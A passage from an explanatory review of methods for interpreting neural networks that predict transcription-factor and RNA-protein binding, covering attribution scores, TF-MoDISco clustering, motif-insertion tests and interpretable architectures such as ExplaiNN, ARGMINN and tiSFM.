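Here α is the fraction of the path already covered, and the integral is the average slope along the path. A program approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at evenly spaced points. If the integral is exact, the scores of all the input numbers add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between the input and the reference.

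We can apply this to the toy OR network by treating a and b as its inputs. Both are 0 at the reference and rise together to 1 along the path. For the first half of the path, r stays at 0, so the slope for a is 1. In the second half, r rises too, so the slope is 0. The average slope is ½, and the same holds for b, so each motif gets a score of ½. The two scores add up to the full output of 1.

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but it runs the network only on those two inputs instead of following a path between them. It records how much each unit's output differs between the two runs. It then works back from the network's output to its input, dividing each unit's difference among the unit's inputs according to how much each one contributed. In the OR network, this also gives each motif ½.

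Both methods require a reference. Wang and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed way to choose one, even though the choice can strongly affect the scores. Suppose a filter has a weight of 3 for all four nucleotides in one column, so the letter there makes no difference. If every entry of the reference is 0, the position gets a score of 3 whenever the filter is active along the whole path. If every entry is 0.25, representing an average letter, the score is 3 − 3 = 0. The second reference gives the sensible answer here, but it is not a real DNA sequence either, and the network was not trained on such inputs.

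Attribution scores also do not show the rule for combining motifs. The table compares three versions of the toy network on a sequence containing both motifs.

| Rule | Change in output after destroying one motif | Integrated-gradients score of each motif |
|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | ½ |
| OR | 0 | ½ |
| Sum: a + b | −1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores for AND and OR, and mutating one motif gives the same change for AND and the sum. Using both methods distinguishes the three cases, but most papers report results from only one.

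### Combining many attribution maps with TF-MoDISco

Each attribution map covers a single sequence, so a researcher cannot tell from one map whether a tall letter belongs to a motif or is noise. The program TF-MoDISco compares the attribution maps of many sequences for one output. It cuts out short stretches with high scores, which its developers call seqlets, and groups similar ones. It then aligns the seqlets in each group and averages them into one motif.

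Suppose three aligned seqlets have scores of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 at one position and 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1 at the next. The averages are 1.0 and 0, so averaging keeps the consistent signal at the first position and cancels the noise at the second. If the errors in different sequences are independent, averaging 100 seqlets reduces them to about a tenth of their original size. Averaging does not remove errors that recur in every sequence, such as those caused by an unsuitable reference. It also does not solve the problem of duplicate motifs, because a site whose scores are close to zero never becomes a seqlet.

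*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2019) describes the use of TF-MoDISco on BPNet, a network that predicts in fine detail where several transcription factors bind. BPNet's developers calculated DeepLIFT scores for its input sequences and used TF-MoDISco to group them into 51 motifs. They then focused on 11 of these, including the motifs of Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4.

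### Do the clustered motifs have the same limits as filter pictures?

Koo and Eddy argue that clustering does not avoid the problems of first-layer pictures. In their discussion, they write that the clustered motifs "also suffer from these same issues", meaning unreliable database matches and missing information about combination and class. They raise the lack of a measure of importance separately.

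The objection about classes fails if researchers calculate the attribution maps for one output at a time and cluster each set separately. A motif from the SRF maps then affects the SRF output in the sequences it came from. Koo and Ploenzke accept that TF-MoDISco should in principle give class-specific motifs. Clustering the maps for several outputs together would lose this advantage.

The objection about combination holds even with separate clustering. In the toy networks, integrated gradients assigns ½ each to GTG and CAC under both AND and OR, so TF-MoDISco would receive the same scores from both networks and produce the same two motifs. Researchers can look up where the seqlets were in the original sequences and find, for example, that two motifs often occur ten letters apart. But that spacing may be a property of the DNA and not of the network, which could use the two motifs independently.

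It is less clear whether clustered motifs measure importance. Their letter heights come from attribution scores, whereas the heights in a filter's logo measure only how specific its pattern is. But Koo and Ploenzke maintain that TF-MoDISco cannot measure a motif's effect size. Adding up the heights would overstate the effect in the toy network, where replacing any letter of a sequence's only GTG lowers the output by 1. The three changes add up to 3, but destroying the whole motif also lowers the output by only 1. The letter scores add up to the motif's effect only if the letters contribute independently. The heights are also averaged over only high-scoring stretches, so they leave out sequences in which the motif was present but had little effect.

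Koo and Eddy's criticism is right about the rule of combination and largely right about importance, but separate clustering resolves its objection about classes. Filling the remaining gaps requires a test that treats a whole motif as a unit.

### Inserting one motif into many sequences

Global importance analysis provides such a test. A researcher chooses a pattern φ, inserts it at the same position in N background sequences and calculates the average change in the network's output:

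I(φ) = (1/N) Σₙ [ f(xₙ with φ) − f(xₙ) ]

Here xₙ is background sequence n. The difference for one background is the local importance of the pattern, and the average is its global importance. Here is an example with four backgrounds:

| Background | Output without the motif | Output with the motif | Local importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
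| 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The global importance is (1.0 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.2)/4 = 0.75. Background 4 might already contain the motif, in which case another copy adds little.

The calculation uses the whole network and one chosen output, and it does not assume that the letters of the motif contribute independently. It keeps the sign, so a motif that lowers the output has negative importance. Koo and colleagues compare it to a randomised trial, with the inserted pattern as the treatment and the same sequences without it as the control group. The network's output replaces a laboratory measurement.

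Nagai and colleagues distinguish inserting a motif, which tests whether it is sufficient to change the output, from removing it, which tests whether it is necessary in a particular sequence. The two tests give different results in the toy OR network. Inserting GTG into a sequence with neither motif raises the output from 0 to 1, but removing GTG from a sequence that also contains CAC changes nothing. For removal, Koo and colleagues suggest replacing the motif with many different random stretches and averaging the results, because any single replacement might create another site by chance. If the sequence contains several copies of the motif, a researcher has to replace them all at once.

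### What the tests found in ResidualBind

Koo and colleagues demonstrated the method on ResidualBind, a convolutional network that predicts how strongly a protein binds a short piece of RNA. They trained a separate model on each of 244 RNAcompete laboratory experiments, which measure a protein's binding to about 241,000 designed RNA sequences of 38 to 41 letters. On held-out sequences, the average correlation between predicted and measured binding was 0.690, compared with 0.409 for DeepBind. But earlier networks had shown much the same motifs in their filters and attribution maps, so the motifs alone could not explain the improvement.

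The protein RBFOX1 binds the RNA word UGCAUG (RNA has U where DNA has T). In silico mutagenesis showed that one sequence with a high predicted score contained a complete copy of this word. In another, even the closest match had at least two wrong letters, but there were several weaker sites. This suggested that the network adds up the effects of several sites. To test this, Koo and colleagues generated 1,000 background sequences and inserted UGCAUG at one, two or three fixed places. The average output rose by about the same amount with each copy. The weaker word AGAAUG also had an additive effect. When two sites were very close together, their joint effect was smaller, as expected if two protein molecules obstructed each other.

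They also inserted all 4,096 possible six-letter words near the middle of the backgrounds. UGCAUG had the highest global importance. The global importance of its single-letter variants correlated significantly with their binding strength in separate laboratory measurements (p = 0.0015). This agreement matters more than the recovery of UGCAUG alone, because the measurements came from a different technique and gave a binding strength for each variant.

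A test on the protein VTS1 showed that ResidualBind's predictions depended on where the motif sat in the folded RNA, which no motif picture could show. VTS1's motif occurred in sequences with both high and low predicted binding. RNA can fold back on itself into a hairpin, which has a paired stem and an unpaired loop at the end. A folding program placed the motif in the loop of the high-scoring sequences and in the stem of the low-scoring ones. Koo and colleagues then designed hairpins in which positions 6 to 16 paired with positions 23 to 33, and inserted GCUGGC into either the loop or the stem. ResidualBind predicted stronger binding when GCUGGC was in the loop than when it was in the stem or at the same positions in random RNA. The network had learned this from sequences and binding scores alone, without any input about folding.

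In another test, a stretch of G and C near one end of the RNA affected the predictions in nearly all the experiments. Koo and colleagues do not know why, but suggest steps in the laboratory procedure could be responsible. So a pattern can have high global importance because the network learned a technical error. Koo and Ploenzke recommend laboratory experiments to check any biological insight drawn from a network.

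Koo and colleagues believe that ResidualBind is accurate mainly because it uses spacing, position and surrounding sequence. They reason that it largely adds up the effects of separate sites, which a much simpler model could also do. The insertion tests show that ResidualBind uses such information, but not how much accuracy it would lose without it.

### The choice of background and of hypothesis

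Global importance depends on which sequences receive the motif. Suppose none of the backgrounds contains GTG and a quarter of them contain CAC. In the toy AND network, inserting GTG raises the output only where CAC is present, so its global importance is 0.25. In the OR network, it raises the output only where CAC is absent, so its global importance is 0.75. If half of the backgrounds contain CAC, the value is 0.5 in both networks. A single number therefore cannot identify the rule. To do that, researchers have to insert the motifs separately and together, as in the pair tests on DeepSTARR.

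Backgrounds that differ too much from the training sequences can also mislead, because the network may respond to them unpredictably. Koo and colleagues compared seven types of background. Three were random sequences drawn from the average nucleotide frequencies at each position, shuffled test sequences, and shuffles that preserved the frequencies of neighbouring nucleotide pairs. The other four were real sequences from each quarter of the range of measured binding. The results for RBFOX1, VTS1 and the G and C effect were consistent across all seven.

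This consistency may be unusual. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that almost any random background would probably work for the RNAcompete sequences, because they were designed to be highly varied. Genomic DNA has more structure. For binding data, Koo and colleagues suggest using real sequences that the protein does not bind, and recommend comparing several kinds of background.

The method also needs a pattern to test. Researchers can try every six-letter word, but the CTCF motif is 19 letters long, and there are about 270 billion possible words of that length. They therefore need another method to propose longer candidates. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, which presents a tool for predicting binding sites in plants, uses TF-MoDISco. For each TF-MoDISco motif, the researchers inserted the best-matching word at five different positions in 1,000 sequences without a binding site. Averaging the changes gave every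 motif the effect size that Koo and Ploenzke had found missing. However, averaging also hid any preference for particular positions, and the best-matching word may overstate the effect of typical sites.

### How reliably attributions recover known motifs

Researchers rarely check whether their attribution method works. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that applied interpretation methods to biological data between 2010 and 2025. In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one such method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the results, and only 2.81% included laboratory experiments. One author checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the extracted information. The search covered proteins and gene expression as well as DNA, so the percentages apply to a much wider field than convolutional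 networks for motifs.

Zhou and colleagues then tested five methods, including in silico mutagenesis, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, on three large DNA models that they had trained to predict the binding of five transcription factors. The methods often gave different explanations of the same prediction. When the team ranked all positions of a sequence by importance, the average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. This is a severe test because most positions lie outside the motif and score close to zero, so small errors easily change their ranking.

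Agreement was better for the 20 highest-scoring positions. For DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the number of positions that both methods chose, divided by the number that at least one chose, averaged 0.494. Two lists of 20 with that ratio share about 13 positions, although Zhou and colleagues take it to mean that the methods agree on fewer than half of the most important positions. No other pair of methods agreed more closely, so the results still give good reason to use more than one.

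Zhou and colleagues tested the scores by finding the motif-length stretch of each sequence with the highest total attribution and measuring how much of the known binding site it covered. For CTCF, the median overlap was above 0.5 with every method. For GATA1 and MAX it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and for SP1 and TBP most sequences had an overlap close to 0.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, object that even random scores produce some overlap. For a motif of length L in a sequence of N letters, they put the overlap expected by chance at L/(N − L + 1), which is 0.039 for CTCF's 19 letters in a sequence of 512. It is higher if the sites are usually near the middle, as they are in binding data. They correct an overlap s for a chance level π with

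corrected recovery = (s − π) / (1 − π)

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. An overlap of 0.50 with a chance level of 0.07 becomes 0.46.

Models were trained repeatedly for the same five proteins, and integrated gradients were calculated. The last column of the table gives the difference in AU-ROC between the full model and a simple classifier based on short DNA subsequences.

| Protein | Training runs | Mean corrected recovery | Range | Advantage over short words |
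|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 5 | 0.568 | 0.503 to 0.678 | 0.319 |
| GATA1 | 5 | 0.409 | 0.271 to 0.491 | 0.240 |
| MAX | 3 | 0.293 | 0.276 to 0.326 | 0.202 |
| SP1 | 3 | −0.009 | −0.022 to 0.001 | 0.094 |
| TBP | 3 | −0.011 | −0.022 to 0.006 | 0.095 |

Recovery was well above chance for three proteins and no better than chance for the other two. Han and Kim say that this overturns the original grouping, in which GATA1 was a difficult case and MAX an easy one. Zhou and colleagues used that grouping to choose the proteins, but GATA1 and MAX were already at similar levels in their own results. Correcting for chance makes little difference when the overlap is high, but it matters more for very low values, where an uncorrected overlap of 0.05 might look like weak evidence of a motif.

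The variation between training runs is more worrying. GATA1's recovery ranged from 0.271 to 0.491, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. A researcher who trained only one model could have concluded that attribution finds the GATA1 motif fairly poorly or fairly well, depending on the run. Han and Kim's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it gives contradictory accounts of whether its main recovery figures come from their own models or from Zhou and colleagues' published plot. The source of the repeated-run figures is clear, because Han and Kim list the result of each run of their own models.

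An attribution method may recover a motif poorly because the model hardly uses it, in which case low attribution scores are accurate. Han and Kim suggest that this is true of the SP1 and TBP models, since short words alone predict binding almost as well. They also point out that the TBP model gave completely random DNA an average score of 0.983, higher than the 0.745 it gave real binding sites. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the MAX model also scored random DNA almost as high as real sites (0.861 compared with 0.873), yet attribution recovered its motif in many sequences.

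Researchers often try to avoid this ambiguity by replacing the highest-scoring letters with N, the symbol for an unknown nucleotide, and checking whether the model's prediction falls quickly. Han and Kim found that this test can fail too. Their CTCF model gave sequences made up entirely of Ns an average score of 0.596, which counts as a prediction of binding. Masking the 128 highest-scoring letters raised its average output from 0.676 to 0.767. The model evidently responds to runs of Ns themselves, so the test does not measure the effect of losing the original letters. Replacing them with varied random DNA, as in global importance analysis, avoids the unfamiliar symbol.

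Both evaluations used large models trained on whole genomes before learning the binding task, so their recovery figures may not apply to small convolutional networks. DeepLIFT almost always found the known motif in Liu and colleagues' small single-protein networks, although that task was easier. For SP1 and TBP, inserting each motif into many unbound sequences would help distinguish the two explanations. If the output rises clearly, the model can use the motif and the attribution method has probably missed it, but if the output barely changes in any realistic background, the low attribution scores are probably correct.

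## Networks designed so that their filters can be read

Researchers can use attribution and insertion tests after training to find what the filter pictures leave out. They can instead restrict the network before training, so that its weights show how it combines motifs and how much each one counts. In *Designing interpretable deep learning applications for functional genomics*, van Hilten, Katz and colleagues (2024) call a model explainable if people can understand why it makes a prediction, and interpretable if they can fully understand how it works inside. A linear model is interpretable because its weights are the whole calculation. Wang and colleagues likewise distinguish methods that identify important inputs, such as filter pictures and gradients, from designs that make the model itself transparent.

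### One filter in each unit

The network described in *ExplaiNN* comes close to a linear model. It consists of many small networks, called units, that share nothing except the input. Each unit has one filter of length 19 with an exponential activation, which encourages whole motifs. The unit keeps the highest score in each window of 7 positions, passes these scores through a hidden layer of 100 nodes and ends with a single number that is never negative. The prediction for task t, before any sigmoid, is

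z(t) = c(t) + Σₖ w(k, t) · u(k)

Here u(k) is the output of unit k, w(k, t) is its weight for task t, and c(t) is a constant. The network combines the units' outputs only by addition, and each unit has one weight per task. The weights therefore form a table of filters against tasks, which researchers would otherwise have to build by nullifying filters one at a time.

For a single sequence, the importance of a unit is its output multiplied by its weight. This product is exactly how much z(t) would fall if the unit's output were zero. It also avoids the problem of rescaling, since doubling a unit's output and halving its weights leaves the product unchanged. Here is an invented example for the task of predicting CTCF binding:

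| Unit | Motif in the filter's logo | Weight for CTCF | Output for this sequence | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CTCF | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | CTCF | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | FOX | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Unit 2 has the largest weight, but the weight has no effect because the unit's output is 0. Someone who looked only at the weight's negative sign might conclude that a CTCF site counts against CTCF binding.

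*ExplaiNN* describes a trained network in which several units with CTCF-like filters had negative weights for CTCF. Their importance was negligible because the network was not using them to predict CTCF binding. The same was true of some units for the CEBP and Ets families. A unit can have a convincing logo and still output almost nothing, because its hidden layer comes between the filter and the output. Even in this network, a researcher can't judge a filter from its logo and weight without also running the network on real sequences.

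The developers calculate a unit's importance for each task as the median product over correctly predicted sequences that strongly activate the unit's filter. This measure has the same weakness as replacing a filter's output with zero, because a unit whose output never varies can still have high importance.

### What ExplaiNN recovered

The developers trained ExplaiNN to predict which of 50 transcription factors bind accessible 200-letter stretches of human DNA. Accuracy levelled off at about 100 units. With that many units, ExplaiNN was more accurate than three ordinary convolutional networks and slightly less accurate than DanQ, which adds recurrent layers to a convolutional one.

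Related proteins often bind similar DNA, so the 50 proteins have only 33 distinct binding patterns. ExplaiNN's filters recovered 19 of them with 100 units and 21 with 300. For DanQ, filter pictures recovered 19 and TF-MoDISco recovered 20. Every method missed at least 12 patterns, and ExplaiNN recovered hardly any more than DanQ. Its advantage is that researchers can read each motif's effect on each protein from the weights and unit outputs. The developers also disabled DanQ's seven FOX filters one at a time. The results agreed with the importance of ExplaiNN's FOX unit, but this method took more computation.

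A unit's importance also helps researchers choose which logos to trust. For each of 163 proteins, the developers trained a separate network with 100 units and tested how well the PWM from each filter predicted binding by itself. For 139 proteins, the best PWM came from one of the ten most important units. *Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities*, which compares methods for finding motifs, also uses ExplaiNN. It trains the network to predict the height of ChIP-seq peaks, so training requires no unbound sequences.

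### What addition leaves out

The restriction reduces accuracy more on DeepSTARR's fruit-fly data. The correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.61 for ExplaiNN and 0.68 for DeepSTARR on developmental enhancers, and 0.71 and 0.74 on housekeeping enhancers. By squared correlation, ExplaiNN accounts for 37% of the variation in developmental enhancer activity and DeepSTARR for 46%. ExplaiNN's developers attribute the gap to interactions between different motifs, which their network cannot learn because it adds up separate units. This is plausible because the insertion tests found such interactions only in DeepSTARR. But the networks also differ in depth and filter length, so the gap can't be attributed to interactions alone.

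ExplaiNN can learn how the distance between two copies of the same motif matters. When its developers replaced each unit's hidden layers with a single maximum over the whole sequence, the effect of distance disappeared, so the hidden layers must have stored this rule. Neither the filter's logo nor the unit's final weight shows it. For an input of 200 letters, a unit has 76 filter weights and about 2,700 weights in its hidden layers. Only the way ExplaiNN combines its units is "fully interpretable", a term its developers apply to the whole network.

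### ARGMINN

Tseng and colleagues designed ARGMINN to learn rules about the order and spacing of different motifs while keeping its filters readable. Its first layer has 8 to 20 filters, and a penalty during training discourages them from reading the same letters. At each position, the penalty compares the filter with the highest score, a, with every other filter b that is active nearby:

penalty = score of b × Σ|weights of a in the overlap| × Σ|weights of b in the overlap|

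Suppose the toy GTG filter and a similar filter for TGA both scan GTGA. Each scores 6, and they overlap on TG. The absolute weights in each filter column add up to 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the two overlapping columns add up to 10 for each filter. The penalty is 6 × 10 × 10 = 600. If the filters matched neighbouring stretches of DNA without overlapping, the penalty would be 0. The penalty therefore discourages two filters from learning the same motif, but still lets them learn different halves of a long one.

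ARGMINN then passes the filter scores, with a code for their positions, to one to three attention layers. Each layer calculates a single query q from a list of numbers called the memory, whereas an ordinary attention layer compares every position with every other. The score of position i is q · k(i)/√d, where k(i) is calculated from the filter scores and position code at i, and d is the number of entries in q. The layer turns these scores into attention weights in the usual way and adds a summary of the highly weighted positions to the memory, so the next layer's query can depend on earlier layers' results. For example, one layer might detect the left half of a binding site, and the next might detect the right half at a suitable distance.

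Every layer of ARGMINN receives the first-layer scores directly, so a high weight points to a specific position in the DNA and the filters active there. After training on real binding data for the protein REST, ARGMINN highlighted the two halves of REST's binding site either next to each other or about 9 to 14 letters apart, which agrees with earlier research.

As in other networks, the attention weights do not show whether a motif raises or lowers the prediction. The small fully connected networks that determine what each layer adds to the memory are no easier to read than those in an ordinary network. Tseng and colleagues found the spacing by measuring the distances between highlighted motifs in the test sequences, so an insertion test would still be needed to confirm that the network uses it.

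### A rule that additive units cannot learn

Tseng and colleagues prove that ARGMINN can represent any rule that first-order logic can express about motifs and their positions. They also give a rule that ExplaiNN cannot represent. Each sequence contains two of the motifs A, B, C and D, and is positive if the pair is A and B or C and D, and negative otherwise.

Suppose motifs A, B, C and D add a, b, c and d to the output, and a sequence is positive if the total reaches a cutoff τ. The positive pairs AB and CD require a + b ≥ τ and c + d ≥ τ, so the four numbers must add up to at least 2τ. But the negative pairs AC and BD require a + c < τ and b + d < τ, so the same four numbers must add up to less than 2τ. No choice of weights can meet both conditions.

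The proof assumes that each unit detects one motif and ignores the others, whereas a real filter might hold parts of two motifs. The result about ARGMINN shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

The experiments give mixed support. The table shows the share of correct predictions on some of the datasets that Tseng and colleagues used.

| Dataset | ARGMINN | Ordinary convolutional network | ExplaiNN |
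|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated TAL/GATA | 88.4% | 83.8% | 85.6% |
| Simulated REST | 88.3% | 77.1% | 85.6% |
| Simulated SPI1/CTCF | 90.9% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Real CTCF binding | 76.9% | 77.5% | 78.2% |
| Real accessibility, HepG2 cells | 73.0% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Real accessibility, K562 cells | 76.2% | 76.8% | 77.4% |

ARGMINN was the most accurate on all six simulated datasets, but less accurate than ExplaiNN on all five real ones in the full comparison. For simulated REST sites, Tseng and colleagues report a much larger gap, 90.9% for ARGMINN and 73.4% for ExplaiNN. Those figures may come from a harder simulation that tested the order and orientation of the site's two halves. In the simulation they describe in detail, the negative sequences contain one half or neither, and an additive network can reject these with a cutoff above the score for a single half.

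On the simulated data, none of ARGMINN's filters showed an irrelevant motif, compared with 22 irrelevant motifs for the ordinary network, 13 for ExplaiNN and 43 for TF-MoDISco. On the real data, the totals were 9 for ARGMINN, 12 each for the ordinary network and ExplaiNN, and 99 for TF-MoDISco. ARGMINN's lead over ordinary filter pictures was therefore small on real DNA, even though the comparison favoured it. The ordinary network pooled only after its third convolutional layer, and in Koo and Eddy's experiments that design left almost no whole motifs in the first layer. Tseng and colleagues also added their penalties to an ordinary network and obtained clean, distinct motifs, so researchers can use the penalties without adopting the rest of ARGMINN.

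Finding individual binding sites in real DNA was much harder. In the simulations, more than 90% of the sites that ARGMINN highlighted were correct. On real data, only 19% to 33% of the highlighted sites overlapped sites found in an independent experiment, and ARGMINN highlighted fewer than 4% of the sites from that experiment. The low coverage is partly expected, because a network doesn't need to use every site that a protein occupies, but it is harder to explain why so many highlighted sites matched no known site.

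### tiSFM and filters with known motifs

A researcher can also set the filters to known motifs before training. ExplaiNN tested this on AI-TAC's data on mouse immune cells, using motifs from JASPAR. With the filters fixed during training, accuracy was much lower than with learned filters, even with 1,492 motifs. When training could adjust the filters, accuracy nearly reached AI-TAC's, but more than 35% of the filters no longer matched their original motif. One that began as TFAP2C ended up resembling EBF1, so its original label would have been wrong.

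Balcı, Ebeid and colleagues (2023), in *An intrinsically interpretable neural network architecture for sequence-to-function learning*, had more success with fixed motifs. Their network, tiSFM, starts with 862 known mouse motifs, and every layer after the filters works with quantities that belong to named motifs. The network first converts each motif's score at each position into a number between 0 and 1, using a scale and offset that it learns for that motif. It then pools the numbers s(i, p) for motif i over all positions p:

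x(i) = Σₚ s(i, p) · exp( αᵢ s(i, p) ) / Σᵣ exp( αᵢ s(i, r) )

The learned parameter αᵢ determines whether extra copies of the motif count. Suppose a sequence has four positions, with a score of 1 at each site and 0 elsewhere. If αᵢ is 0, the formula gives the average, which is 0.25 for one site and 0.5 for two. If αᵢ is very large, it gives the maximum, which is 1 in both cases. In the trained network, motifs with little information content tended to have low values of αᵢ. This is biologically plausible, because a protein that binds weakly may need several sites.

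The next layer lets motifs change one another's effects:

x′(i) = x(i) · sigmoid( Σⱼ A(i, j) x(j) )

If A(i, j) is 2 and no other motif affects i, motif i keeps half its score when j is absent and 88% when x(j) is 1. The final layer adds up the adjusted scores, with one weight for each motif in each cell type.

Balcı and colleagues retrained AI-TAC on their version of the data and compared the share of variation that each network predicted. tiSFM predicted more for every group of cell types, even when its filters were fixed, and had about a third as many parameters. This result differs from that of ExplaiNN's experiment, probably because of tiSFM's pooling and interaction layers, although the two teams also used different motif collections and prediction targets. Both networks had modest accuracy, and AI-TAC predicted 10% to 31% of the variation, depending on the cell group.

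Balcı and colleagues then let the filters change for about ten more passes through the data. This improved accuracy, and 92% of the filters still resembled their own starting motif more than any other. ExplaiNN's filters could change throughout training, which may be why so many drifted from their original motifs.

The final weights agree well with known biology. In all ten training runs, the motifs with the largest weights included those of Pax5 and Ebf1, which control the development of B cells. But a researcher who read only these weights would miss CTCF, which had the largest total influence on other motifs in the interaction layer although it was not among the top motifs for any cell type. Named filters can also point to the wrong protein. tiSFM gave a high weight to Hoxc9 in blood stem cells, but Balcı and colleagues think the protein involved is probably Hoxa9, whose motif is very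 similar.

The restrictions also limit what tiSFM can find. It could miss patterns absent from the motif database. Its interaction layer comes after pooling, so it can't use the distance or orientation between motifs. The model uses the same interactions for every cell type, although two proteins can interact only in cells that contain both. Balcı and colleagues tried to include distance by putting an attention layer before the pooling, but the final weights then recovered fewer known regulators and varied more between training runs.

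Researchers have tried other ways of building biological meaning into a network. *Inherently interpretable position-aware convolutional motif kernel networks for biological sequencing data* presents a network that compares motifs by both content and position, aiming to make later explanation unnecessary. Van Hilten and colleagues describe visible neural networks, in which each unit stands for a gene or biological pathway and receives input only from things known to be related to it. Like tiSFM, these networks depend on how complete that knowledge is.

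### Readable designs or later explanation

Tseng and colleagues accept that readable networks may be slightly less accurate, and argue that ordinary networks gain some of their accuracy from signals that do not help biologists understand gene regulation, such as the share of G and C in a sequence. Some of their evidence supports this. When they changed that share in simulated test sequences, ARGMINN's accuracy fell less than that of the other networks. ARGMINN was also better at distinguishing mutations that change DNA accessibility from those merely correlated with such changes. This matters more than one or two percentage points of accuracy to someone predicting the effects of mutations. But a network may also use the share of G and C because it affects accessibility, in which case a design that discourages its use would hide some of the biology.

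Networks designed to have readable filters are not always less accurate than ordinary ones. ExplaiNN was more accurate than the ordinary network on four of Tseng and colleagues' five real datasets, and tiSFM was more accurate than AI-TAC. The clearest loss of accuracy is on DeepSTARR's data, where interactions between different motifs seem to matter.

Another argument for readable designs is that explanations computed after training can be unreliable. Tseng and colleagues applied integrated gradients, a version of DeepLIFT and in silico mutagenesis to the same network and sequences. Some methods gave the true motifs positive scores and others gave them negative scores. Tseng and colleagues describe the network as almost perfectly accurate, but their results list an accuracy of 83.8% for an ordinary network on that task. If this was the same network, some of the disagreement may reflect what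 it had failed to learn.

Researchers may not know in advance which rules a network should be allowed to learn, which is a reason to explain the network after training instead. The magazine Lab Manager reports an example from BPNet, the network whose attribution maps TF-MoDISco grouped into motifs. Its developers used it to discover that the protein Nanog binds cooperatively when copies of its motif recur at intervals that place them on the same side of the DNA helix. Julia Zeitlinger, one of the developers, said the team had not specifically searched for this pattern. tiSFM could not have learned it, because its pooling discards distances. An ExplaiNN unit might have learned it, but in its hidden layers, where researchers would have needed later tests to find it.

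*Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics* argues more broadly that a list of motifs does not capture how their strength and arrangement affect gene regulation, and recommends training neural networks to learn these effects. Balcı and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that the later layers of deep networks mostly refine motifs and do little to learn complex rules, since tiSFM performed well with fixed motifs. *Early feature extraction drives model performance in high-resolution chromatin accessibility prediction* partly supports this view, reporting that several kinds of network reached similar accuracy when given the same type of early processing block. However, each block contains several layers and can combine simple patterns itself, so the result does not show that single filters are enough.

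The ExplaiNN paper suggests training both kinds of network and using the readable one if the unrestricted one is not substantially better. This test is sensible for listing the main motifs and their effects in each cell type, but less suitable for discovering rare rules. A spacing rule that affects 1% of enhancers would barely change the average accuracy, so the two networks could score about the same even if only the unrestricted one had learned it. The unrestricted network is therefore better for finding such rules, provided researchers test what they find with inserted motifs and then in the laboratory.

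Researchers are also trying to make explanations produced after training more reliable. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) presents a procedure for finding which units of a trained network encode motifs, with statistical limits on the error rate. The procedure identifies clusters of units, then uses attribution maps to show what they respond to. In a convolutional network that predicts DNA accessibility in different cell types, the clusters corresponded to known motifs. The method does not assume that each motif has its own filter, so it can be used on networks not designed to be readable.
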